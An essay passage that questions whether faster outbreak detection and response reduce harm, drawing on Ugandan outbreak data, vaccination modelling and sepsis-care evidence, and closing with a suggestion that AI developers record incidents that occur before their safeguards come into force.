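Fieldhouse and colleagues point out that timeliness metrics are based on the untested premise that shorter delays reduce harm. Their own comparison gives a reason to question it. In 2018, Uganda detected and notified outbreaks faster than the WHO African Region as a whole, but its outbreaks lasted longer from start to end.

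The definition of an outbreak's end may differ between the two sets. The Ugandan set also left out diseases that only people carry. Quick detection may do less to shorten an outbreak of anthrax or Rift Valley fever, because infected animals can keep passing the disease to people.

A similar mismatch appears within Uganda. After adjustment for the type of disease and past experience with it, outbreaks in 2020 and 2022 moved from detection to response at less than a third of the 2018 rate, but from start to end at more than five times the 2018 rate. If a fast response were the main thing that shortened outbreaks, the start-to-end rate should have fallen too. This is weak evidence that speed doesn't matter, because each calculation used only about 50 outbreaks and 2018 may have had some unusually long ones.

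Duration is also a poor measure of harm. Even an Ebola outbreak of one case lasts well over a month, because of the 42-day wait before it is declared over. Counts of cases and deaths would be better measures.

Simulations of those outcomes support faster vaccination, though the benefit depends on the disease. *Estimating the impact of decreasing vaccination response times for outbreaks* modelled campaigns that start within 15 days of an outbreak's beginning, the total that 7-1-7 allows. These campaigns reduced expected cases and deaths by about 80% for cholera and 35% for meningitis, and, where routine vaccination was low, by up to 55% for measles and 35% for yellow fever. Campaigns in poorer countries typically take months to begin, so they could save a lot of time. But such models show only what faster vaccination would achieve if campaigns worked as assumed.

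Evidence from real patients is harder to interpret because patients with complex conditions tend to be treated later and to die more often. The effect seen in care homes could shrink if researchers adjusted for how fast each outbreak was spreading, as the apparent benefit of SEP-1 did when Rhee and colleagues adjusted for complex cases.

A fast response most likely helps when a hazard is still growing and the responder has a measure that works, as with vaccination in a cholera outbreak. Nobody knows how much speed helps with AI safeguards, because nobody has a series of past crossings with recorded harms. Developers could start such a record by noting, beside each delay, any misuse or incident that occurred between the earliest possible start and the day the safeguards came into force.
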